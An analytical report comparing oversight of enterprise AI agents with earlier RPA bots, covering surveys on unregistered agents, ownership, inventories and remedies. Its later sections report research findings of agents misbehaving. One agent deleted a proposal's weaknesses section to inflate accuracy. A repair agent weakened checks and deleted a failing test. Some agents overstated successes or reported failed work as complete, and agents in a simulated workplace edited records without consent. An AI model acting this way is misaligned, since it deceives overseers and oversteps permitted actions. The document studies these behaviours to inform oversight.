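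*The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 82% of enterprises had discovered at least one AI agent or workflow "that security or IT did not ..." The Alliance's headline was that these enterprises "have" unknown agents, which is less precise because respondents had already found the agents they reported. A company that never looked would have found nothing and been counted in the other 18%, so the high figure may partly reflect good searching.

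If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them claimed high visibility and had found an unknown agent (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). Their claims may still have been accurate. CSA's explanation is that many organizations see enough to run their agents day to day, but not enough to be sure that every agent has limits and an owner.

One missed agent is also enough to put a company among the 82%. If each new agent has a 1% chance of being left off the register, a company with 170 agents has an 82% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁷⁰). A company with 17 agents, each with a 10% chance of being left off, has an 83% chance. The second company is ten times as likely to miss any given agent, but both companies would probably give the same survey answer.

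Respondents most often found the unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms (47%), followed by developer-made workflows and online business software with built-in automation (40% each). Employees use these tools to automate small chores, as citizen developers did with RPA. CSA points out that making an agent there can feel like making a shortcut, so employees may not think to ask for approval.

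The same respondents took more care over new agents than old ones. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% clearly documented what their agents were for and 68% reviewed permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. GSA's bot program had the same imbalance. The evidence for it is stronger because auditors read GSA's access records, while the survey relied on respondents' descriptions of their own practices.

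### Who is responsible for agents' access

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on another online survey CSA ran that month, of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. CSA asked which team was primarily responsible for how agents log in to systems and what they can reach. Security teams were the most common answer (28%), followed by development or engineering (21%), IT (19%) and identity teams (9%). Another 9% reported no clear owner.

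Of Baron's respondents, 77% named one team as primarily responsible for agents' access, but that team differed from company to company. Baron's heading for this result, that no single team owns agents' access, is therefore true of the sample as a whole, not of each company. RPA programs also differed in which team was in charge. GSA ran its bots from the finance office and the Turkish municipality ran its bots from IT, and neither choice by itself left a bot without an owner.

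A team that controls access doesn't necessarily answer for any particular agent. CSA came closer to that question by asking who is responsible when an agent does something unintended:

| Who is responsible | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Security or IT teams | 28% |
| Development or engineering teams | 25% |
| Business or product owners | 18% |
| Several teams together | 9% |
| The person who started the agent | 6% |
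| Unsure | 15% |

Fewer than one in five respondents placed responsibility with the people whose work the agent does, namely business or product owners, who are the nearest equivalent of a bot's process owner. The 15% who were unsure are at least as worrying, because they work in IT or security and would probably be among the first people called if something went wrong.

CSA also asked how clearly organizations could distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, and 32% said "very clearly." The title of the press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), counts the other 68% as unable to do so clearly. But that group includes everyone who chose a weaker answer, and some of them could probably tell the difference most of the time. In the same survey, 69% at least somewhat agreed that they could trace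 an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them.

The difficulty comes largely from agents using accounts that are not their own. In a survey question that allowed several answers, 43% of organizations said they used shared or generic service accounts for agents, 31% said they ran agents under a person's identity, and 36% said they gave agents their own identities. An agent that runs under a clerk's identity creates the same confusion as an attended bot.

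A later survey found that software developers' agents also commonly act under borrowed identities. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) describes a survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries by the security company Palo Alto Networks. At 53% of organizations, agents' activity appeared under a developer's identity or access token, so investigators there first have to work out which actions were the developer's. Two in five organizations could not reconstruct what an agent had done.

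### Registers and a forecast of 150,000 agents

Fewer surveys have asked whether organizations keep a list of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance asked this in a September and October 2025 survey, which drew 285 responses and was commissioned by Strata, a company that sells identity software. Its report, *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), found that just over half had some kind of list, with 21% keeping a register that updated in real time and 32% keeping records that did not. Another 32% planned to build a register within a year, 8% had none, and 9% were unsure.

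Some organizations recorded their agents in more than one place. CSA found that 60% used a custom or standalone database, 42% used their identity provider's software and 34% used an internal service registry. These add up to more than 100%, so some companies would have to combine several lists and remove duplicates to get a full count.

Only 28% of the Strata respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in every environment, far below the 69% in the Aembit survey. The surveys' different wording probably explains most of the gap. Another 46% could trace actions in some environments, bringing the Strata total to 74%.

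Strata (2026) calls ownership of agents fragmented because 39% of respondents named security as the owner, 32% IT and 13% an AI team. These answers again show that companies differ from one another, but not that any one company had divided the job.

Gartner (2026) found that only 13% of organizations think they have the right governance for AI agents. This figure measures opinion, and Gartner announced it without giving the sample size or the question it had asked. Gartner also forecast that an average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, but the forecast isn't evidence that anyone has lost track of agents.

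The forecast requires the number of agents to grow more than 20-fold every year for three years. A company with 100,000 employees would then have three agents for every two people, so Gartner must be counting small assistants that employees set up for themselves. The organizations in the Strata survey expected much slower growth. Cloud Security Alliance reported that 58% estimated they had between one and 100 agents, and that 31% expected to have between 101 and 500 a year later. The survey covered various kinds of organizations rather than the Fortune 500, but planning a register around Gartner's number would still be unwise.

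### Why people claim more visibility than they have

Two more surveys included both a broad question about visibility and a narrower one. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a research firm surveyed 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries in March 2026. Okta sells identity software, including a product for agents.

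| Source | Broad claim | Narrower result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token | 68% had high confidence in their visibility into agents | 82% had found unknown agents in the past year |
| Zorz | 84% had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 49% could see and audit every action an agent took |
| Okta | 90% of executives were confident in their visibility into AI tools | 52% of workers had used an AI tool without approval |
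| Riley, on Palo Alto Networks | 97% were at least somewhat confident they could secure their AI | 36% could monitor AI behavior in live use |

Zorz's article offers the cleanest comparison because the same people answered both questions. Of those surveyed, 84% claimed visibility, but only 49% said they could audit every action. A security manager can honestly claim visibility after looking at a dashboard, but auditing every action requires complete logs. The gap suggests that many people answer the broader question about visibility from a general impression.

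Okta's comparison is weaker. It asked executives about "visibility into AI tools being used across your organization" but asked workers whether they had "ever used an AI tool for work WITHOUT explicit approval" from IT or security. The executives and workers may have come from different companies. An executive could also know that employees use unapproved tools, and a worker who tried an unapproved chatbot once in 2023 would count among the 52%. Still, the workers' reasons help explain why official lists are incomplete. Of those who used unapproved tools, 80% found it easier to use their own accounts and 57% thought approval was too slow or difficult. Staff at the Norwegian energy company built their own bots for a similar reason, to get around the IT department's backlog.

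Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, told Zorz that organizations put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." In the survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

Some organizations that used RPA also knew less about their bots than they thought. Telefónica O2's security team didn't know about a bot that was running, while HUD's list included bots that nobody used. The surveys of agents mostly cover the first kind of error, missing entries, so they wouldn't detect a company whose register is full of unused agents.

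### How much weight the surveys can bear

Token, Aembit, Strata, Okta and Palo Alto Networks all sell products that are easier to sell if companies believe they have lost track of their agents. Sponsors helped choose the questions in at least two of CSA's three surveys, and the headlines emphasize the more alarming reading. CSA's own analysts interpreted the results of all three, and the sponsors' interests don't make the answers false. Still, the results that help a sponsor least, such as the 77% who could name a team in charge of agents' access, deserve somewhat more trust.

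The respondents also weren't a random sample. Random samples of 228 and 418 people would have margins of error of about 6.5 and 5 percentage points, which are small enough for most purposes. Self-selection creates more uncertainty than that, because security staff who have just found an unknown agent may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about agents, and nobody can correct for this without knowing who declined.

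Respondents may also have been counting different things. Okta defined agents as "autonomous systems that can make decisions and take action without human intervention," but its first example was Microsoft Copilot, which many employees know as an assistant that drafts text and summarizes meetings. CSA's survey for Token counted agents and workflows together, so respondents might have included ordinary scripts. In the Aembit survey, 63% agreed that teams in their organization described agents inconsistently, and CSA saw signs of the same confusion in the Strata respondents' estimates.

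Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey that counted RPA as one of five categories of AI. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Of these, 56% said their RPA could work within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval, as the invoice bot has done since long before anyone called it autonomous.

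In that survey, 25% of companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly reported "loss of visibility, control or agent permissions." This is much lower than the 99% in the Palo Alto Networks survey that had found ungoverned AI in the past year. Business managers may notice less than security staff, and losing control of AI is worse than finding some that nobody had registered. The questions are too different to average the results or treat the later ones as evidence of a trend.

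### What official inventories count

The US government publishes a large inventory of its AI, though it counts uses rather than agents. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611 use cases in 56 agencies, up 105% from 2024. FedScoop reported growth of nearly 70% in the same inventory, so the two outlets evidently used different 2024 totals. The inventory includes projects not yet in use and retired projects (about 9%), and excludes the Department of Defense.

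The IRS defines a use case as an application of AI to a particular business need, and one use case may involve several models. One inventory entry could therefore cover many agents or none. The inventory is still useful evidence about registers because auditors have checked parts of it.

The IRS listed ten use cases in its first public inventory, in August 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified 43 others that the agency had begun by then but did not add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. The first list therefore held about a fifth of the use cases it might have included. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool to identify possible insider threats among users of its systems, but it did not add the tool to the inventory until June 2025. Officials attributed some of the delays to changing rules about which technologies to include and to the time it took to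 tell staff about those rules. A company that has not decided what counts as an agent can expect similar delays.

Auditors found that 73 of the Department of Agriculture's 82 AI use cases lacked authorization to operate and were missing from the department's cybersecurity records, according to ExecutiveGov. GSA's security plans had similarly left out bots. The USDA Office of Inspector General (2026) made recommendations, and the department's chief information office agreed with all four.

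Federal agencies have had to disclose their AI uses since 2020, but the Small Business Administration (SBA) didn't release its first inventory until March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). From 2021 to 2023, SBA officials believed they had nothing to report. In 2024, they had an internal inventory but didn't publish it, citing missing documentation and staff turnover.

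Academic researchers have studied how agents work more than how many there are. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) presents 20 case studies, based on interviews and chosen for variety. That is a sensible way to learn how companies build agents, but it can't show how many there are. No study appears to have checked an organization's list of agents with the people who use them, as HUD's evaluators did for bots.

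### Old and new remedies

The main proposed remedy is an inventory of agents. Gartner recommends a central one that covers both approved agents and those that employees have set up on their own. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that an organization needs to know which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also wanted each agent to have an "agent card", a short label that includes evidence that the agent has only the access it needs.

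A register of AI agents needs to list an owner for each one. Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent should own the outcome, while the head of security decides what it may access and how quickly someone can stop it. In practice, he says, security becomes the owner when a company names nobody else.

*Control 3.6*, part of a framework for financial firms that use Microsoft's software, sets out how to find agents that have lost their owners. It treats an agent as orphaned in any of five situations:

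- The agent has no assigned owner.
- Its owner or sponsor has left.
- The person who built it has left.
- Someone has deleted the environment it ran in.
- Nobody has used it for a set period, usually 30 to 90 days.

Microsoft's dashboard of "ownerless" agents covers only the first situation, so a firm that relied on it would miss most of the others. Under the framework, firms have between seven and 30 days, depending on the risk, to assign an owner to an ownerless agent or shut it down. To find agents that never entered the register, administrators need to separately compare everything running in the firm's Microsoft environment with the register.

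These checks would still miss an owner who had moved to another department, and the limit on inactivity would not catch an abandoned agent that is still running. As with an orphaned bot, somebody has to ask the named owner whether they are still responsible for the agent.

An expiry date means someone has to answer that question. If an owner has to renew an agent every year, the agent stops when the owner doesn't respond. The drawback is that a useful agent may stop because its owner was on leave, so the owner and a deputy should get a warning first. Access can also expire at the end of each task. In the Aembit survey, 32% chose such short-lived access as one of the capabilities that would most help them use more agents safely. A third of respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed.

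All four remedies have predecessors in RPA:

| Remedy for agents | Earlier version for bots | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Register | The Federal RPA Community of Practice advised listing every automation and its credentials | GSA had an inventory but didn't monitor the bots on it |
| Named owner | The community advised recording a human sponsor or custodian for each bot | GSA's custodians never got access to the logs |
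| Expiry date | GSA's 2020 policy required a review every year before a bot could continue | The program did not complete the reviews |
| Detection of orphans | MuleSoft's software alerted administrators when an asset lost its last user | The alert ignored bots that had lost only some of their people |

Most of the advice for agents is therefore the same advice organizations were given for bots. It worked poorly for bots, usually because organizations wrote the rules down but gave nobody the time or access to follow them, and repeating the advice won't fix that.

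The software, at least, has improved. Finding an unregistered bot usually meant comparing schedules and login records by hand, whereas some products now search for unregistered agents continuously. But only 9% of organizations in the Palo Alto Networks survey could automatically discover and classify ungoverned AI. The framework for financial firms also describes a Microsoft feature that prevents people from publishing an agent without an owner. This check is automatic, but it guarantees an owner only on the day the agent goes live.

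## What changes when the automation can adapt and decide

Organizations lose oversight of bots partly because bots follow fixed rules and depend on particular screens. Other causes are organizational, such as people changing jobs and busy teams no longer reading logs. Replacing bots with AI agents changes the technology, but not the staff turnover or the teams' workload.

TinyFish, a software vendor, argues in its newsletter that RPA's questions about ownership, audits and lost knowledge "carry over almost exactly" to agents. This is mostly true of ownership but less true of breakage, because an agent can adapt to a changed screen, which prevents the breakage but creates another problem.

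### Building an agent by describing the task

*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compares how long it took to set up the same practice tasks with UiPath's RPA software and with an agent from the AI company Anthropic. Building a UiPath bot to watch a stock price took about 38 minutes, while writing the agent's instructions for that task took about 10. For copying data from invoices, the times were about 240 and 15 minutes. The researchers timed each setup only once, and the 240 minutes included an hour spent correcting a developer's mistake. But the difference is believable, because the agent's instructions for the stock price task were five short lines of English.

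Bots spread to departments because office staff could build them without IT developers. Agents take even less skill to build, so they will spread the same way, probably faster. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established RPA and workflow platforms now let users add agents to workflows that typically run unattended.

A builder who gives instructions in plain language can also leave some decisions out. The invoice bot's developer had to write a rule for invoices without an order number, even if the rule only sent them to a queue. Someone who tells an agent to "enter the invoices" may never think of that case, and the agent will have to decide what to do with them.

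Agents often act on unclear instructions without asking for clarification. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the agent made changes without asking first in 38.8% of 495 test runs where the instructions were ambiguous and it should have asked. *AM-Bench* (2026) also found that agents rarely asked for clarification when instructions left the agents' limits unclear. In an extreme example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent received vague instructions to make sure a proposal was accepted. It deleted the section on weaknesses and raised the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%.

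An agent that asks about everything isn't much use either. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the model that most often asked unnecessary questions also completed the fewest unambiguous tasks. Clearer instructions work better. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), agents solved more tasks reliably after researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success. Somebody therefore still has to think through the exceptions, which is the part of building a bot that's easy to skip when the instructions are in plain language.

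### Ownership of work that agents pass on

Ownership drift happens when people leave or change jobs, so it also affects AI agents. With the same staff turnover, the names on an agent's record go out of date as fast as those on a bot's.

An agent can also interfere with other people's work. In the simulated workplace of *CoworkerBench* (2026), agents edited, reassigned and published records before their owners had agreed. They also relied on summaries or assumptions when they could have asked the colleague who knew the answer. A bot changes only the records its developer programmed it to change, so its process owner has less to track.

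Some agents hand part of their work to other agents. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing on a law journal's blog, describes systems in which one agent divides a request among specialized agents, often built by different companies. She argues that emerging liability rules still assume a single agent. An invoice agent might pass a foreign tax question to another vendor's agent. The company's register would list the invoice agent and its owner, but might not list the agent that answered the question. RPA schedulers could also start several bots, but only ones that someone had set up in advance.

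### How agents cope with changed screens

A bot that can't find the amount box often stops. This is expensive, but it brings someone back to the bot, and that person may also notice that its documentation is old or that nobody needs the bot anymore. An agent may read the labels, find the box and carry on.

Průcha and colleagues saw this with a form whose layout changed every round. The agent consistently found the right fields, but its software froze before it could finish. The bot completed all ten runs, so a developer who expects a layout to change can prepare a bot for it. The agent was less reliable on the other two tasks, succeeding in nine of ten runs on the stock price and six of ten on the invoices.

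In other tests, the agents in *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) recovered from 67% of errors that would have stopped a fixed script. Simpler software can adapt too. *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) describes a program that searches the page for a replacement when it can't find a button, saves what it finds and tries again. It marks the step as failed only if the search finds nothing, so when a workaround succeeds, there is no reported failure for anyone to investigate.

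The invented company with 100 bots and 600 disruptive screen changes a year illustrates the trade-off. Suppose its bots stop visibly after 90% of the changes and do wrong work unnoticed after the other 10%. Suppose also that agents would adapt correctly to 85% of the changes, stop after 5% and do wrong work unnoticed after 10%.

| Result in one year | 100 bots | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct adaptations | 0 | 510 |
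| Visible stops | 540 | 30 |
| Unnoticed wrong work | 60 | 60 |
| Hours spent on visible stops, at four hours each | 2,160 | 120 |

The agents save 2,040 hours, more than the 1,800 hours that proper oversight of the 100 bots would have taken. But staff repaired each bot more than five times a year, and they would repair each agent only about once every three years. Staff who repair a bot may also notice a silent failure. With agents, the company would have to schedule checks for silent failures, using some of the time it saved.

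The result depends mainly on how often agents make mistakes that no one notices. Agents should avoid some silent failures that bots can't. For example, if an update swapped the boxes for net and gross amounts, an agent that read the labels would probably still fill them in correctly.

### How often agents miss a problem

For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites and changed them in controlled ways. Eight models passed an average of 54.3% of the checkpoints on the original sites and 45.8% after the researchers moved, rotated or resized items on the screen. When buttons needed a double click without a message saying so, the average fell to 26.2%. Graduate students passed every checkpoint in all versions. Under the changed clicking rules, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

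Newer models would probably score higher, but the problem had not gone away later in 2026. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, most of them running on GPT-5.5, with 42 kinds of ordinary disturbance, such as pop-ups and slow loading. The share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three attempts fell for every agent, by 13.8% to 78.6% of its original level. Average safety scores also fell. The drop may be exaggerated, because each run was limited to ten steps and closing a pop-up could have used up steps that the agent needed.

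*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured more directly whether agents notice trouble, by putting faults into the software tools that six models were using. Agents treated an error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. The second figure may overstate how often they noticed the fault, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

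So the agents relied heavily on error messages, much as staff rely on a bot's exception queue. The test used simulated tools and included some small, older models. A current model might miss fewer wrong values, but the gap between the two kinds of fault is large enough to take seriously.

An agent's own report reveals failure less reliably than a breakdown does. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) examined agents' final reports on programming work. Agents reported the step complete and mentioned no shortcoming in 52% of failed steps and 73% of successful ones, so a clean report is weak evidence that the work is right.

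Outside checks help more. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that programming agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents operating ordinary programs through the screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because they had little feedback to confirm a fix. Office work is closer to the screen tasks, because the finance system will accept a wrong amount without showing an error.

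### Repairs that only look right

Companies can also use language models to repair the automation itself. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied repairs after software updates that changed results without causing an error. After one update, a function that adds numbers became more accurate, so its totals no longer matched those already stored in a ledger.

When repairs came from a fixed menu, a check with typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong ones. Adding one unusual input, written from the update's release notes, cut this to 6.5%. The extra input also helped when models wrote whole programs, but with GPT-5.6-luna the share of wrong programs that passed fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. That model wrote few wrong programs, and they were harder to catch.

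Given this finding, a company that gets advance notice of updates, as BankX did, could use the release notes to write a test for each change before its agents encounter it.

The agent that makes a repair should not control the test. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a repair agent weakened some checks and, on its seventh retry, deleted a test scenario that kept failing, so a manager who looked only at the result would have seen a pass.

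### Bringing people back without a breakdown

Agents that save and reuse procedures can go out of date, as bots do. *SKILL.nb* (2026) tested this with real versions of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. One agent completed 88 of 180 tasks on a new version when it started fresh, but only 62 when it used procedures saved on an old version. Another agent's total fell from 90 to 70. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such saved procedures, reports that current systems mostly lack ways to detect outdated ones.

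SKILL.nb's own agent checked the screen before and after each step. If the saved program no longer worked, the agent used a written description of the step instead. It completed 111 tasks with old procedures and 110 without them. The system also counted repairs to each procedure and could withdraw one that needed too many.

A company could count an agent's workarounds to replace the warning it used to get when automation broke. The agent would record every workaround, and the custodian would have to review the third one in a month, even if all three seemed to succeed. This takes little extra work because the software already detects when a saved step has failed. The count won't include cases where the agent misreads a screen without detecting a problem, so somebody still needs to compare a sample of finished entries with the original invoices.

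Builders can also remove the signal on purpose. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a bot and an agent that downloaded breast-scan reports for a clinic. The researchers instructed the agent to work around technical error messages and not restart. That is a sensible way to finish the job, but the clinic would also need a record of the workarounds.

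The bot collected all 142 required reports over two rounds. The agent missed five in the first round and none in the second, a week later, which shows that an agent's results can vary even when the task and its surroundings stay the same. Because the laboratory's website did not change between rounds, the study did not test whether the bot or the agent would handle a redesign better.

### Teams of agents that check less

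Agents that divide a task among themselves can neglect checks, just as people who share responsibility for a bot can. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents served business goals better than single agents, but kept less closely to the values their developers had trained into them.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

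It was impossible to do both. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up, and the researchers measured the share of sepsis cases each program caught.

Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model. A company therefore can't assume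 that a team of agents will be safer if it uses a more capable model.

Another model read the transcripts of every run and found that teams were less likely to try the finished program on real data, discover harmful results, or fix the ones they discovered. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. This fits what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group do less because others could act. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The model that read the transcripts had already seen each program's results, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

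Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including having agents review one another's code and telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification for the whole system.

The result resembles the gap among GSA's eleven roles, none of which included running an unattended bot day to day. In both cases, someone needs the authority to do a task that cuts across everyone's roles. An agent can take the lead on safety, but it can't answer to an auditor, so the team also needs a human owner.

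All five models came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* reports finding the effect several times in a simulated company, after removing problems from earlier setups. This outside support is modest because the blogger also found it very hard to design a good test of agent teams.

### Behavior that changes with the model

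A bot's program stays the same until somebody edits it, but an agent can start to behave differently when a supplier updates the language model it runs on. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of an update that slightly changes the format of a model's answers and so crashes the program that reads them. A crash is at least visible, but if the updated model began to accept slightly larger price differences on invoices, the change might go unnoticed.

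Change controls for bots usually begin when a developer submits a change. For an agent, the company also needs to know when the supplier plans to change the model, and to test the new version before the agent uses it.

A small test may not reveal that an update has made an agent less accurate. Suppose an invoice agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and an update doubles this to 4%. In a batch of 40 invoices, the updated agent would make 1.6 errors on average, up from 0.8, and would have about a 20% chance of making none. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to check about 1,100 invoices, or 28 batches, from each version.

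Staff could save work by giving both versions the same invoices and concentrating on the entries that differ, but some entries would differ even without an update. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

### AI as a log reader

An AI reviewer can read far more than a custodian can. Srinivasan and colleagues used a model to review every agent's transcript, whereas weekly log reviews at GSA would have been roughly a full-time job. Lack of time is therefore a much weaker reason not to monitor.

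Reviews by models are useful but imperfect. Kraishan used a model to classify whether agents had noticed a fault, and its classifications matched a human's in 85.9% of the 92 cases both had coded. Chen and colleagues used a model to audit their rules for judging repairs. Human reviewers examined 11 of the cases where the model had flagged a rule as too strict and upheld none of them. If staff have to investigate many false alarms, they may stop reading the alerts.

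Some faults are also hard to find in a log. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) treats an explicit tool error as easy to detect. A request that goes to the wrong tool is harder to detect, because the reviewer has to know which tool the agent should have used.

AI can't remove the main obstacle to monitoring at GSA, the custodians' lack of access to the logs. An AI reviewer needs that access too, and a person has to act on what it finds. The failure to carry out monitoring therefore recurs, although companies now have a cheaper way to deal with it.

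### Savings and staff knowledge

Savings estimates still go unchecked with agents because managers have little reason to revise a generous one. Counting completed cases partly solved this for bots, but the count is less reliable if it comes from agents that report unfinished work as done. Running costs also need checking. In the clinic study, the agent cost $0.187 per report and the bot $0.030. The agent used a low-cost model, and prices change quickly, so a company should measure its own cost per correct case.

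One part of the knowledge that organizations can lose through automation, the written procedure, should be easier to keep with agents than with RPA. A clerk can read an agent's instructions without learning RPA software, and the agent can describe what it did. But these descriptions need checking, because agents in *CoworkerBench* sometimes stated an unverified cause, rule or reason as fact. People also have to read the descriptions, and AccComp's accountants stopped looking at their software's explanations.

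Staff are likely to lose hands-on skill faster with agents than with bots. Clerks kept some practice by handling the invoices the bot couldn't process, but an agent that handles most of those too would leave them with almost none. This is a prediction based on how the work is divided, since nobody seems to have compared how quickly staff forget a task in the two cases.

### The case against the comparison

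The best argument against expecting AI agents to repeat RPA's history is that they can help with their own oversight. An agent can write its own documentation, search the company's systems for unregistered automations, and read another automation's log and explain what went wrong, none of which an RPA bot could do. Organizations neglected this work partly because it was tedious and took staff time, so reducing the effort it takes could matter a great deal.

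*Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes how this could work for repairs. Fixed rules handle known failures, and agents investigate the rest by reading logs and written procedures. A policy determines whether a person must approve the repair. The system then confirms that the repair worked and records the episode. *CAGE-1* (2026) adds that a company's agents should stop or ask for help when their authority is unclear or their sources conflict. Both designs are sound, and either would restore part of the signal people got when bots broke.

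Companies can also learn from what happened with RPA. In one small example, the clinic's agent used the same fixed rules as the bot for choosing reports and avoiding duplicates, so it had fewer decisions to get wrong. TinyFish is more pessimistic, saying that the teams deploying agents are rarely the ones that managed RPA, but it gives no figures. The same people may well run both when a company builds agents on its old RPA platform.

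There seems to be no published evidence yet that either advantage has improved oversight in a real organization. The tests show that agents can read logs and that checks at each step can keep old procedures from failing, but not that a company with these tools has a more accurate register, finds errors sooner or removes access faster. A useful study would compare companies that once ran large bot fleets with similar companies that did not, and check how many of each group's agents have a current owner and a recent review.

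Until someone does that, the verdicts rest on laboratory tests and on how organizations behaved with bots:

| Mechanism | Depends mainly on | Verdict for agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of building | Both the technology and the organization | Recurs, probably faster | One small timing study; tests with unclear instructions |
| Ownership drift | The organization | Recurs, with added gaps when agents use other agents | Ordinary staff turnover; simulated workplaces |
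| Breakage | The technology | Changes form: fewer visible stops, more errors that look like finished work | Several tests with changed screens and faulty tools |
| Unperformed monitoring | The organization | Recurs, but costs less to fix | GSA's experience; tests of AI reviewers |
| Unchecked savings | The organization | Recurs | Federal audits of bots; tests of agents' completion reports |
| Loss of written procedures | The technology | Weakens, if people check and read the records | Reasoning from how people instruct agents |
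| Loss of hands-on skill | How the organization divides the work | Recurs, probably faster | Earlier cases of automation; no direct test with agents |
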